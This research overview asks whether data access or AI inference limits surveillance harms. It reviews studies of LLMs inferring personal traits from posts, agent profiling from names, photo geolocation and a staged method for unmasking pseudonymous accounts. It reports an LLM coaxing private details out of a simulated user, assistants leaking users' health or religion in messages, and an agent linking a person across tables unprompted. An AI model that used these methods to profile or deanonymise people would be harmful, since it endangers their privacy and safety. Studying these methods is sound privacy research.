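# Data Access and Inference Capability as Limits on AI Surveillance Harms

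## What does it mean for data or inference to be the binding constraint?

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to gather, search and interpret records about people. Governments use it to look for suspects and threats, and some also look for dissidents. Companies use it to advertise, set prices and screen applicants. Much of this is profiling, which means assembling or inferring facts about a person to judge, predict or influence them.

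Profiling requires data access and inference capability. Data access is the legal, technical and financial ability to obtain records about people. An organisation can collect the records itself, compel someone else to hand them over, or buy them from a data broker, a company that sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Inference capability is the ability to draw conclusions that the records do not state, and is measured by accuracy, cost and speed.

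Data and inference capability have both grown. Phones log where their owners go, card companies log what they buy, and storage is now so cheap that much of this stays on file, as the security technologist Schneier (2026) notes in *AI and Spying*. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read messages, transcripts and reports that earlier software could do little more than search by keyword. Lawmakers and campaigners disagree about whether data or inference now limits the harm. The answer matters for policy because most proposed rules act on one or the other, and restricting the plentiful one may achieve very little.

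### From a record to a harm

Suppose a woman's weather app logs her phone's location. In the collection step, the app's owner stores the log and sells it. In the linkage step, a buyer notices that the phone spends every night at one address, looks up who lives there, and attaches a name to the log. In the inference step, the buyer sees that the phone also spends three hours every second Thursday at a cancer clinic and concludes that she is having chemotherapy. In the action step, an employer sees the profile and drops her job application.

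Government profiling can follow the same steps. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes US agencies that buy location and browsing records, join them to other files, and can now use LLMs to infer beliefs and associations from the combined data. The government may then put a person on a watchlist, refuse them immigration benefits or question them further at the border.

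AI can add to a harm without inferring anything. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, separate attribute inference, where a model deduces a trait that nobody stated, from aggregation, where it finds facts already scattered in public. In their example, ChatGPT's "deep research" feature, which searches the web at length, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page. A pet's name is a common answer to password-recovery questions, so a thief could use it to take over an account. The name was already public, but finding it would have been tedious without the model.

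### The kinds of harm

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the legal scholars Citron and Solove distinguish physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms to help courts decide which injuries deserve a remedy. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) points to empirical research in which people's experience of privacy harms differs greatly from the legal categories. A coarser division, by what each harm requires, is more useful for deciding whether data or inference is the binding constraint.

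Exposure, in which someone learns what a person had kept private, often requires no inference. Citron and Solove recount how the dating app Grindr shared its users' HIV status, which the users had entered themselves, with analytics firms. In another case, a man bought Amy Boyer's personal data, including her workplace address, from the broker Docusearch and then killed her at work.

Persecution is punishment for beliefs or associations, and it depends on someone with power choosing to act. Unfair treatment includes being refused a job or charged more for insurance; Citron and Solove give the example of employers and insurers who obtain data from period-tracking apps. Manipulation depends more on inference. One definition they cite is an intentional attempt to influence someone "by exploiting a bias or vulnerability", and people seldom tell marketers what their vulnerabilities are.

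Self-censorship may require only a belief that someone is watching. After the news about Grindr, users told the press they would stop disclosing their HIV status on any dating app. Calo's *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* defines objective privacy harm as the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person, and classes unease about generalised surveillance as subjective harm. US courts have struggled with subjective harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to Army surveillance of civilians, the Supreme Court held that a merely subjective "chill" was not a substitute for showing specific harm. So a rule against acting on profiles could prevent much objective harm but leave self-censorship largely unchanged.

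Wrong conclusions injure people whose profiles misdescribe them. Improving inference capability has opposing effects on this injury, because better accuracy reduces it while lower cost leads to many more people being judged.

### Binding constraints, complements and substitutes

The term "binding constraint" comes from economics and operations research. A textbook exercise on O'Reilly's site describes a factory that makes camshafts and gears. The best production plan uses all the factory's labour and machine time but leaves 1,700 pounds of steel unused. Labour and machine time are the binding constraints. The leftover steel is called "slack", and having more of it would not increase output.

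*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applies the idea to poor countries where many things are wrong at once. In its model, every distortion has a multiplier, λ, equal to the welfare gained by easing that distortion slightly, leaving aside effects on the others. A constraint that does not bind has a λ of zero. The full effect of a reform is λ plus its knock-on effects on every other distortion. Because nobody can estimate those knock-on effects well, the paper advises governments to ease the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the most obvious one. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing by lifting the tax if its firms do not want to invest.

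In surveillance, the binding constraint is the input whose loosening would most increase the outcome, given the current levels of the other inputs. Economists look for constraints to relax because they want more growth, whereas a privacy law is meant to tighten one. Tightening a slack input has no effect until the slack is gone, but a severe enough cut will make any necessary input bind.

How far this reasoning applies depends on how the inputs combine. Complements are inputs that are useless without each other, such as an archive of records and a model that can read them. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani show what happened when only one complement grew in Ghana, where schooling expanded greatly after 1970 while income per person stagnated. They argue that telling whether skills are the binding constraint requires examining the other inputs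 too. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Solow-Niederman (2022) finds a similar dependence between the organisations that collect personal data and those that process it.

Data and inference are partial substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for having less of the other. A good model may guess from a person's posts what their medical file would have stated, and a buyer who has the file doesn't need the guess. At the extremes, though, data and inference are complements, because neither is useful without the other.

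The binding constraint can differ by harm and by actor. A stalker needs one address and hardly any analysis. An advertising company may hold years of messages but lack a cheap way to interpret them. A small police force can rent the same model as a national intelligence agency but cannot obtain the same records.

### An invented agency

A hypothetical agency holds records on 1,000,000 people and employs 100 analysts, who each work 160 hours a month. If a profile takes 8 hours, the agency can produce 2,000 a month and would need more than 41 years to profile everyone. Labour is the binding constraint and data is slack, because hiring 100 more analysts would double the monthly output, while adding records on another million people or losing half the existing records would not change it.

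If a model can write the same profile for 3 dollars, the agency can profile all one million people in its records for 3 million dollars. Records on another million people would let it write another million profiles, and losing half its records would halve the number. Cutting the price further, to 1 dollar, would save 2 million dollars but add no profiles. Data is now the binding constraint, even though no rule about data has changed.

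The arithmetic is too simple in at least two ways. Extra data could help even the understaffed agency by showing its analysts which 2,000 people to read about first. The arithmetic also measures how many profiles the agency can produce rather than how much harm results. Someone still has to refuse the visa or go to the person's home, and a cheap model doesn't increase the number of officers available to do that.

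Still, the example's test can be applied to real evidence by holding one input fixed, varying the other, and seeing what changes. An experiment that runs old and new models on the same text holds the data fixed, while applying old methods to newly obtained records holds inference fixed. Data and inference are rarely so easy to separate in historical cases. Google once spoke of using the content of Gmail messages to personalise advertisements and later gave up the practice, "almost certainly", in Schneier's view, because the keyword data was so poor. If so, Google had plenty of mail and was limited by inference. But Schneier is guessing at Google's motives, and fear of offending users would also explain the decision.

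### Precision, recall and base rate

The agency's profiles were assumed to be correct, but real profiles contain errors. Three measures describe how much those errors matter. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases the system finds. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population searched.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the agency's million people are planning an attack, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A system finds 90 of them, so its recall is 90 percent. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or 9,999 people. Only 90 of the 10,089 people flagged are plotters, so its precision is below 1 percent. Now suppose a system with the same error rates looks for something common, such as support for an opposition party, which 300,000 of the million share. It flags 270,000 people correctly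 and 7,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 97 percent. A tool could therefore be nearly useless for finding terrorists but quite good at sorting a population by politics.

An agency may use a system even if its precision is low. Just Security observes that an analyst may reasonably fear blame for missing a flag more than blame for acting on a false one. In that case, the errors harm the people on the list rather than the agency, which has little reason to shorten the list.

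### Two theses and a third possibility

Schneier states the inference thesis most clearly. He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went, whom they talked to and what they bought, from spying, which captures what they said. Computers made surveillance a mass activity years ago, but mass spying remained impractical because a person had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. AI now does this in bulk. Security Boulevard's *AI and the Golden Age of Surveillance* (2025) calls the old bottleneck of clerks, analysts and filing systems "a de facto Bill of Rights". Sarah Hamid of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the journalist Kugler that the technical bottleneck has shifted from collection to the speed of analysis. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a February 2026 statement, which The Spokesman-Review quotes,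 that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. The company was then in dispute with the Pentagon over such uses.

On the data thesis, the records are the main concern, and capable models make an old problem more urgent. Almost anyone can buy access to models, which keep improving, while a legislature can identify the companies that collect and sell records and forbid the sale. Some records are also revealing without sophisticated inference. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, notes that brokers have sold the locations of people visiting abortion providers. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic*, has argued for nearly a decade that data for sale is as sensitive as what the government collects directly. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming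 for Your Data*, accordingly asks Congress to stop agencies from obtaining Americans' information without a warrant through brokers and foreign-intelligence programmes.

Few people hold only one of the two theses. FAI's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports that Amodei himself has proposed closing the broker loophole, and Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, want both data protection and AI regulation. The disagreement is over whether limiting data or limiting inference gives more protection for the effort.

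According to Harvard's Growth Lab, a binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore expensive, but Gizmodo describes the Department of Homeland Security buying phone location data cheaply. This suggests that data is not the department's binding constraint today. The low price is not an argument against restricting the data, because the data is cheap partly because the law allows its sale.

A third possibility is that the real limit is law and the willingness to act. American agencies used paper files to persecute people for their politics. In written testimony to a House committee, Hamadanchy (2026) cites COINTELPRO, the FBI programme to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups. A federal court later held it responsible for at least 204 burglaries and 20,000 days of illegal wiretaps, and for using 1,300 informants. According to Just Security, an Army programme during the Vietnam War ran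 some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

Those cases show that persecution does not require modern data or modern inference. They are weaker evidence that data and inference make no difference, because the Army needed roughly one agent for every 67 files. If will and law are the only limits, larger datasets and less labour-intensive analysis should not much change how many people such campaigns reach, but if labour was also a limit, campaigns with the same aims should now reach many more.

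## What can AI infer about a person from lawful data?

If labour limited the political files of the 1960s, how far AI would extend such a campaign would depend on how much labour it saves and how often its conclusions are right. Researchers have measured both using lawful data, including public forum posts, web pages and shared photographs, but there is still little research. Mireshghallah and Li surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade and found that fewer than 8 percent dealt with inference, aggregation or leaks through AI agents.

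A skilled investigator could always deduce a good deal from lawful data. If a model only matches the investigator at a lower price, the new risk falls on people who were never worth an investigator's time. But if it can infer more than the investigator, people can no longer judge whether a post is safe by imagining what a clever human reader would deduce from it.

### How attribute inference works

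*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about an intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". An LLM is given the comment and a list of attributes to look for, such as location, age and income. It picks out the unusual phrase "hook turn" and guesses Melbourne, because it learned in training that drivers make hook turns mainly there. It can also give second and third guesses, with reasons for each. Another comment, about watching *Twin Peaks* after school, suggests someone in their late forties, because the series first aired in 1990.

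Neither comment states a city or an age, and the writer probably saw nothing private in either. The model needs no special training for the task and no other records about the person.

### From Facebook Likes to Reddit comments

Computers could infer personal traits long before LLMs existed. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook Likes, demographic profiles and psychological test results of more than 58,000 volunteers. Their statistical model reduced the Likes to a smaller set of patterns and learned which traits each pattern predicted. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it could tell them apart 85 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent for gay and straight men, and 95 percent for Black and white Americans. Finding a small minority in a whole population is much harder,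 because when few people have a trait, a larger share of those the model flags will be false positives.

Traits that vary by degree were harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income in 2,623 Americans, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in income. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reviews meta-analyses that found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for personality.

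These models had to learn every link between Facebook records and personal traits from examples, so the researchers needed volunteers who would share both. Few organisations could assemble such a dataset. An LLM already has the general knowledge it needs, so someone can use it to infer a stranger's traits from their posts alone. LLMs therefore removed a data requirement as well as a labour requirement.

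Staab and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The models guessed eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its first three was right 95 percent of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 98 percent, and least accurate on income, at about 63 percent.

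Every model read the same comments, but better models extracted considerably more from them, a difference that reflects inference capability alone. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51 percent and the largest 66 percent, well behind GPT-4.

The researchers had spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves, or 13 minutes per profile. They estimated that the model would cost a hundredth as much as human labelling and take 1/240 of the time, or under half an hour for all the profiles.

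The 85 percent figure measures only how often a model's guesses matched the researchers' labels. Unlike the models, the researchers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, so the test could hardly show a model outperforming people. The best hint that one sometimes did comes from 51 labels that the researchers could work out only from the name of a forum, such as one for Houston residents. GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone.

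The labels also cover only attributes that people had managed to infer. The main test used 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160 for 520 people and eight attributes, so wrong guesses about the remaining three-quarters would not have lowered a model's score. The researchers had also placed about three-quarters of their labels in the two easiest of five difficulty grades.

But GPT-4 did more than repeat what users had written. After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying words from their text, it still got about 55 percent of locations right, down from 86 percent.

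### Profiles from long posting histories

Staab and colleagues gave the model a user's comments all at once. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four agents, programs that use an LLM to carry out a series of steps. One agent plans, one collects posts, one extracts attributes and one resolves contradictions. AutoProfiler also looks for any attributes the posts reveal, rather than a fixed list.

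AutoProfiler with GPT-4 correctly inferred occupation for 95 percent of 300 synthetic profiles. Staab and colleagues' older method scored 74 percent with GPT-4 and 78 percent with the newer GPT-5. The results for age followed the same pattern. On this test, organising the work better improved accuracy more than upgrading the model did, so inference capability can grow even without access to a better model.

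The evidence from real accounts is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It inferred about 86 attributes per person, more than half of them sensitive, such as health problems or family troubles. In one illustration, a user reveals his height by worrying about fitting into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car. Two authors checked 1,000 attributes and agreed with nearly all of them, but nobody asked the users whether they were correct. The check shows that human readers would draw the same conclusions from the posts, but those conclusions could still be false.

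The researchers could compare the results with outside information for 220 Twitter accounts belonging to public figures, academics and PhD students. For these accounts, 86 to 90 percent of the attributes GPT-4 inferred were judged correct. Another copy of GPT-4 judged the results for the public figures, using its existing knowledge of each person.

AutoProfiler profiled a Twitter user in about 30 seconds, at a cost of 59 cents. Du and colleagues estimate that a human profiler would need roughly an hour. Nothing in their results suggests that AutoProfiler found anything a patient human reader would have missed, and they acknowledge that it works less well on people who post little.

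### Starting from a name

A profiler often knows a person's name but has no account of theirs to read. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a person's full name and affiliation, such as a university, and let it search the public web. The agent used each fact it found to decide what to look for next. It found some facts stated on a page and worked out others by combining several pages, so the experiment mixes attribute inference with aggregation.

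The main test covered 30 consenting computer scientists, all first authors at a recent conference. Human experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all of them correct. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent produced 96 claims per person for less than 3 dollars. About 89 of them (93 percent) were correct and about 7 were false.

Chen and colleagues report over 90 percent accuracy within 10 minutes for under 3 dollars, but the cost and time figures come from different runs. The 3-dollar run used Gemini and took 21 minutes per person, longer than the experts took. A run with GPT-4o took 5 minutes and reached 92 percent accuracy, but the model refused 30 percent of the cases. A second test, in which 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked their own profiles, better supports the speed and accuracy claims. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, took 6 minutes per person and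 refused no cases, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of what it found.

The Gemini agent outdid the experts by recording far more from each source. It drew on about 13 web addresses per person, while the experts drew on about 15. Part of the gap may also come from how finely each side divided its findings, and the experts might have found more if they had kept going.

For one volunteer, the agent combined café posts from one city, weekend posts from another and reviews of expensive restaurants in both. It inferred the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed the findings and was shocked, because no single post contained them. A private detective could have made the same deductions, but very few people have ever had a detective go through their posts and reviews.

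The same study shows how much a model depends on access to data. Without web access, GPT-4o offered about 4 facts per person, none of them correct. With ordinary web search, the same model offered about 8, and 71 percent were correct.

Chen and colleagues describe the exposure they measured as a potential upper bound. Half of their main participants were academics, who are unusually easy to profile because universities and publishers document their careers.

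### What an assistant's messages reveal

AI assistants now write to hotels, colleagues and restaurants for their users, using what they have stored about those users. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a recipient could infer something the user had never chosen to share. Each of its 950 synthetic cases combined an invented user, records of one sensitive attribute in the assistant's memory, and an errand such as booking a room. A second model read only the assistant's reply and guessed the user's private attributes. To account for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the second model's success rate when the memory held no sensitive records.

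When the researchers told the assistants not to overshare, three of the five models named the sensitive attribute in less than 1 percent of cases. The second model could still infer the attribute within three guesses in 25 percent of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 16 percent for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For example, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, which suggests that the user has diabetes, or insist on a return trip before sundown on Friday, which suggests that the user is an observant Jew.

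The researchers counted a case as a leak if any of five drafts revealed the attribute, so a user who sends only one message runs a lower risk. The study also used invented users and had a model guess the attribute, so it doesn't show how often a real hotel clerk would notice or care.

The assistant created the evidence for these deductions by mentioning needs that the errand did not require it to disclose. This is a bigger concern than the guessing model's skill, because an attentive clerk could make most of the same deductions. Capable assistants may therefore increase the amount of revealing data as well as the ability to interpret it.

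A malicious chatbot could also get people to reveal personal information in conversation. Staab and colleagues considered it unethical to test this on real people, so they simulated 224 conversations. In each one, a copy of GPT-4 tried to learn the location, age and sex of a character played by another copy, which had instructions not to reveal them. The first copy guessed correctly 59 percent of the time.

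### Locating photographs

Radu Casapu is the world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where Google took a Street View image. He explained his reasoning about one picture to Georgia Tech (2026). A red hip-shaped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal, and what looked like eucalyptus trees narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia. The wide, flat signposts are common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

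*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with Casapu and two other leading players on 500 Street View scenes. The players named the right country 90 to 97 percent of the time, and the strongest models did so 88 to 91 percent of the time. The players were still slightly ahead, but they rank in roughly the top 0.01 percent. Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models.

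The models were much worse at explaining their answers and often cited details that were not in the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that they recognise a country straight away and then look for evidence to support it. If he is right, the progression from clue to knowledge to guess describes a model's written explanation, but may not be how it reached the answer.

A stalker usually needs a more precise location than the country. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could infer such locations from 500 photographs that the researchers took on iPhones, mainly in California, including selfies and pictures of homes. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the threshold at which California law treats a location as sensitive. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning did this for about 12 percent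 of photographs with one guess, roughly twice the rate of non-experts recruited online. GPT-5 reached 22 percent with three guesses. The researchers deliberately included clues such as house numbers and licence plates, so a typical family photograph may be harder to locate.

Newer models have done better, although the results depend heavily on the pictures. In *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40 percent of European street scenes within half a kilometre of where they were taken. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24 percent of a varied set of Flickr photographs within one kilometre. It named the right country for 66 percent of a separate set of street-level images.

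Jiang and colleagues also found that specialised location systems owed much of their apparent lead to matching pictures by the same photographer. These systems compare a picture with a large reference collection, which often contains other pictures by the same person. One leading system, GeoRanker, placed 25 percent of the Flickr photographs within one kilometre. When the researchers removed the photographers' other pictures but kept the collection the same size, its score fell to 12 percent. Two of the general-purpose models, which use no reference collection, then ranked first and second.

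This result gives some support to both the inference thesis and the data thesis. A stranger with one photograph and no archive can now pay to use the strongest tool in the comparison. But GeoRanker's success doubled, with no change to the model, when its archive happened to include the photographer's other pictures.

### The cost of a profile

The savings vary more than the headline ratios suggest, partly because the human comparisons differ so much.

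| Study | Material | Human time per person | AI time and cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments | About 13 minutes | 1/240 of the time, 1/100 of the cost |
| Du and colleagues | Twitter posts | About 1 hour | 30 seconds, $0.59 |
| Chen and colleagues (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Public web | 18 minutes | 21 minutes, under $3 |

At these prices, profiling a million people would cost between about 590,000 dollars and 3 million dollars. The upper figure matches the price assumed for the invented agency, but people need much less than the 8 hours per profile assumed there. At an hour per profile, the agency's 100 analysts could profile 16,000 people a month and would need about five years to profile a million. Labour was therefore never much of an obstacle to profiling a few thousand suspects, and the savings matter most to an organisation that wants to profile everyone.

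None of these prices includes checking the results. Chen and colleagues report that a single tool could produce around 8,000 facts, and that checking so many by hand took so much labour that they limited their main test to 30 people. An organisation would still need much of that labour if it had to be right about each person, but not if it were willing to act on profiles that each contain seven false statements.

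## Can AI identify people behind pseudonyms?

An employer or police force can do little with a profile of a pseudonymous account if it doesn't know who owns the account. Re-identification means linking a record or account without a name to the person behind it. The same techniques can link two accounts that someone has deliberately kept separate, which gives a profiler more material.

### Why free text used to be safe

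Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can single a person out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known results. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film website IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of where a person was and when could pick out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

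These attacks worked on structured data, meaning tables in which every record has the same kinds of entry. A short program can compare such records. The Netflix attack scored each candidate by how closely their ratings matched the target's, gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and named the best candidate only if that candidate's score was clearly higher than the rest.

Forum posts have no columns to compare, so an investigator had to read them, note the clues and look for someone who fitted. This could take hours and was worth doing only for important targets, so most people who wrote under a pseudonym were safe.

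### Matching accounts in four stages

Lermen and colleagues used LLMs for each part of the investigator's work. In their main test, the attacker has someone's LinkedIn profile and wants to find that person's account on Hacker News, a technology forum.

In the extract stage, an LLM reads each account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the writer, such as jobs, cities and interests. In the search stage, another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing embeddings takes little compute, so the system can quickly pick the 100 closest accounts out of tens of thousands. In the reason stage, an LLM reads those 100 summaries and chooses the most likely match or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. In the calibrate stage, the system gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.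 Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall.

The researchers could not check the system's answers for truly anonymous users, so they collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had posted the link on Hacker News. An LLM removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from these users' Hacker News accounts. The researchers then mixed the accounts with those of other users to make a pool of about 89,000.

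They also made artificial pairs of accounts by splitting Reddit users' histories. For 9,781 people, they separated comments in Reddit's main film forum from comments in five smaller film forums. For another 5,000, they separated older comments from newer ones, left a one-year gap between them, and added 5,000 other people's accounts to the pool as decoys.

### An agent with web search

Lermen and colleagues tested a simpler attack that skips the stages. They gave an LLM agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed, and asked it to find each person on the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, which is 67 percent recall at 90 percent precision. Each attempt cost between 1 and 4 dollars. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours, although they did not time one.

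The agent's success depended heavily on what people had written. It named 13 of 25 Reddit users who posted in academic forums, but only 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice in a software forum. Without direct identifiers, many of the career posts were generic remarks about software that thousands of people could have written.

Everyone in these tests had disclosed their identity somewhere, since otherwise the researchers could not have checked the answers. They were probably less careful than someone hiding from an employer or a government, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for that reason. The split Reddit accounts have a different weakness, because both halves come from a person using one account in the usual way, whereas someone with a secret second account may write about other things there.

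### Varying the method and the data

The Hacker News test directly measures inference capability because every method used the same people's profiles and posts. At 99 percent precision, a version of the old Netflix attack found 0.1 percent of the matches. Searching by embeddings found 4.4 percent, and adding the reason stage raised this to 45.1 percent. The paper elsewhere gives 33 percent for what appears to be the same setting, so the 45.1 percent figure is uncertain, but either would be a large improvement over embeddings alone.

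The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older Netflix attack. It used much less of the text because the researchers had to reduce each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. But the attack would have had nothing to compare without an LLM to fill in the checklist from the Hacker News posts.

With the method held fixed, recall in the film forums rose with the number of films a person had mentioned in both halves of their history. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for people with one shared film, 8.4 percent for two to four, 23.2 percent for five to nine, and 48.1 percent for ten or more. Making the model reason for longer had a much smaller effect, raising overall recall in the same test from 5.2 to 8.5 percent.

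Data and inference capability seem to complement each other here. The Netflix attack identified almost no one from years of Hacker News posts, and the LLM system identified almost no one from one shared film. But the two sets of figures can't show which input matters more, because they come from different people at different levels of precision, and there is no common scale for comparing a better method with nine extra films. People who discuss ten films may also write more distinctively in general, so the extra films may not explain the whole increase in identifications.

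To test how data and inference interact, an experiment must vary both. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did this with the original Netflix records. The researchers drew pools of 1,000 users and gave an attacker two to eight of a target's ratings, with some scores and dates randomly shifted. The attacker was either the original method or an LLM agent with plain-language instructions. The table gives the percentage of targets each attacker matched to the right record, with the original method at its better setting.

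| Ratings known | Original method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

When the attacker knew only two ratings, switching from the original method to GPT-5 added 19 percentage points, while keeping the original method and learning two more ratings added 32. With eight ratings, the original method was already almost perfect, which left little room for a better model to improve the result. In this experiment, more data and better inference could mostly substitute for each other.

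This result probably differs from the Hacker News one because the records take a different form. Film ratings are already in a table, so an attacker with enough of them hardly needs AI. To use forum posts, an attacker needs a tool that can read them, and without one, more posts don't help. LLMs have therefore made the most difference for records written in prose.

### Larger pools and people with no match

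Identifying someone gets harder as the pool of candidates grows. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. Each tenfold increase in the pool reduced recall by about 9 percentage points. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45 percent with a million candidates and 27 percent with 100 million, but the researchers did not test pools near those sizes. Recall fell faster with embedding search alone, which would find nobody in a pool of 10 million if its decline continued.

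A harder problem is that many accounts have no match at all. In the tests described so far, the right answer was always in the pool. A company that compares anonymous complaints on a forum with its list of employees will find that outsiders wrote most of them, and every outsider is a chance to accuse an innocent employee. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision with a formula, which in simplified notation is:

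precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool, and T is recall. W is the share of accounts with a match for which the system picks the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match for which it names anyone.

Suppose, hypothetically, that T is 45 percent and that W and F are both 1 percent. If the company checks 10,000 accounts and all of them belong to employees, the system names 4,500 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so its precision is 98 percent. If only 100 of the accounts belong to employees, the system names 45 of them correctly and 1 wrongly, and it wrongly links 99 of the other 9,900 accounts to employees. Precision falls to 45 out of 145, or 31 percent, even though T, W and F have not changed. The company can recover some precision by raising the confidence threshold, but the system will then identify fewer people.

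Lermen and colleagues report that their system does well even when very few accounts have a match. On the Reddit histories split by date, they calculate that it could find about 9 percent of the people with a match, at 90 percent precision, if only one account in 10,000 had one. Among 10 million accounts, 1,000 would have a match, and the system would find about 90 of them. For 90 percent precision, it could make only about 10 mistakes across all the remaining accounts, or about one per million accounts.

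The experiment included only 5,000 accounts without a match. A single mistake among them would have meant an error rate 200 times too high, so the result must come from a threshold at which the researchers saw no mistakes. But zero mistakes in 5,000 is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as 1 in 1,700. At that rate, the system would produce about 6,000 false names alongside the 90 correct ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the names would be correct. The evidence is too limited to show whether searching a whole population for a few hidden people would work.

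AI can identify pseudonymous authors more reliably when the search is narrow. An attacker who already knows that one of 50 colleagues wrote a post starts with a small pool that almost certainly contains the author. This kind of information can help the attacker as much as a better model would.

### Interviews, searches and chats

Anthropic inadvertently provided a more realistic test in December 2025, when it published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had removed names and some other details. The 125 scientists interviewed described recent research projects, often at length.

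Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work and had an LLM agent look for it. The agent found the publication in 6 cases, including some dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the speaker. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li told Anthropic about the findings, and Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

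Other researchers got similar results with their own methods. Lermen and colleagues judged that their agent had correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists, and Ko and colleagues counted 6 as confirmed. Two studies covered all 1,250 interviews. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, traced 53 to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, counted 43, or 3.4 percent, after requiring the same name in at least three of four runs. A model can repeat the same mistake across runs, however, and only Anthropic could confirm any of these names.

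The share is low partly because most people's work leaves little on the web to match. Ko and colleagues saw the same pattern in other records. They chose 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, each of which repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. Their agent identified 10 people whose identities they could confirm. It identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with names removed. Most of the conversations only narrowed the possibilities to a broad group.

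An agent may also identify someone without being told to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked a routine business question about the tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77 percent of cases, and GPT-5 in 13 percent.

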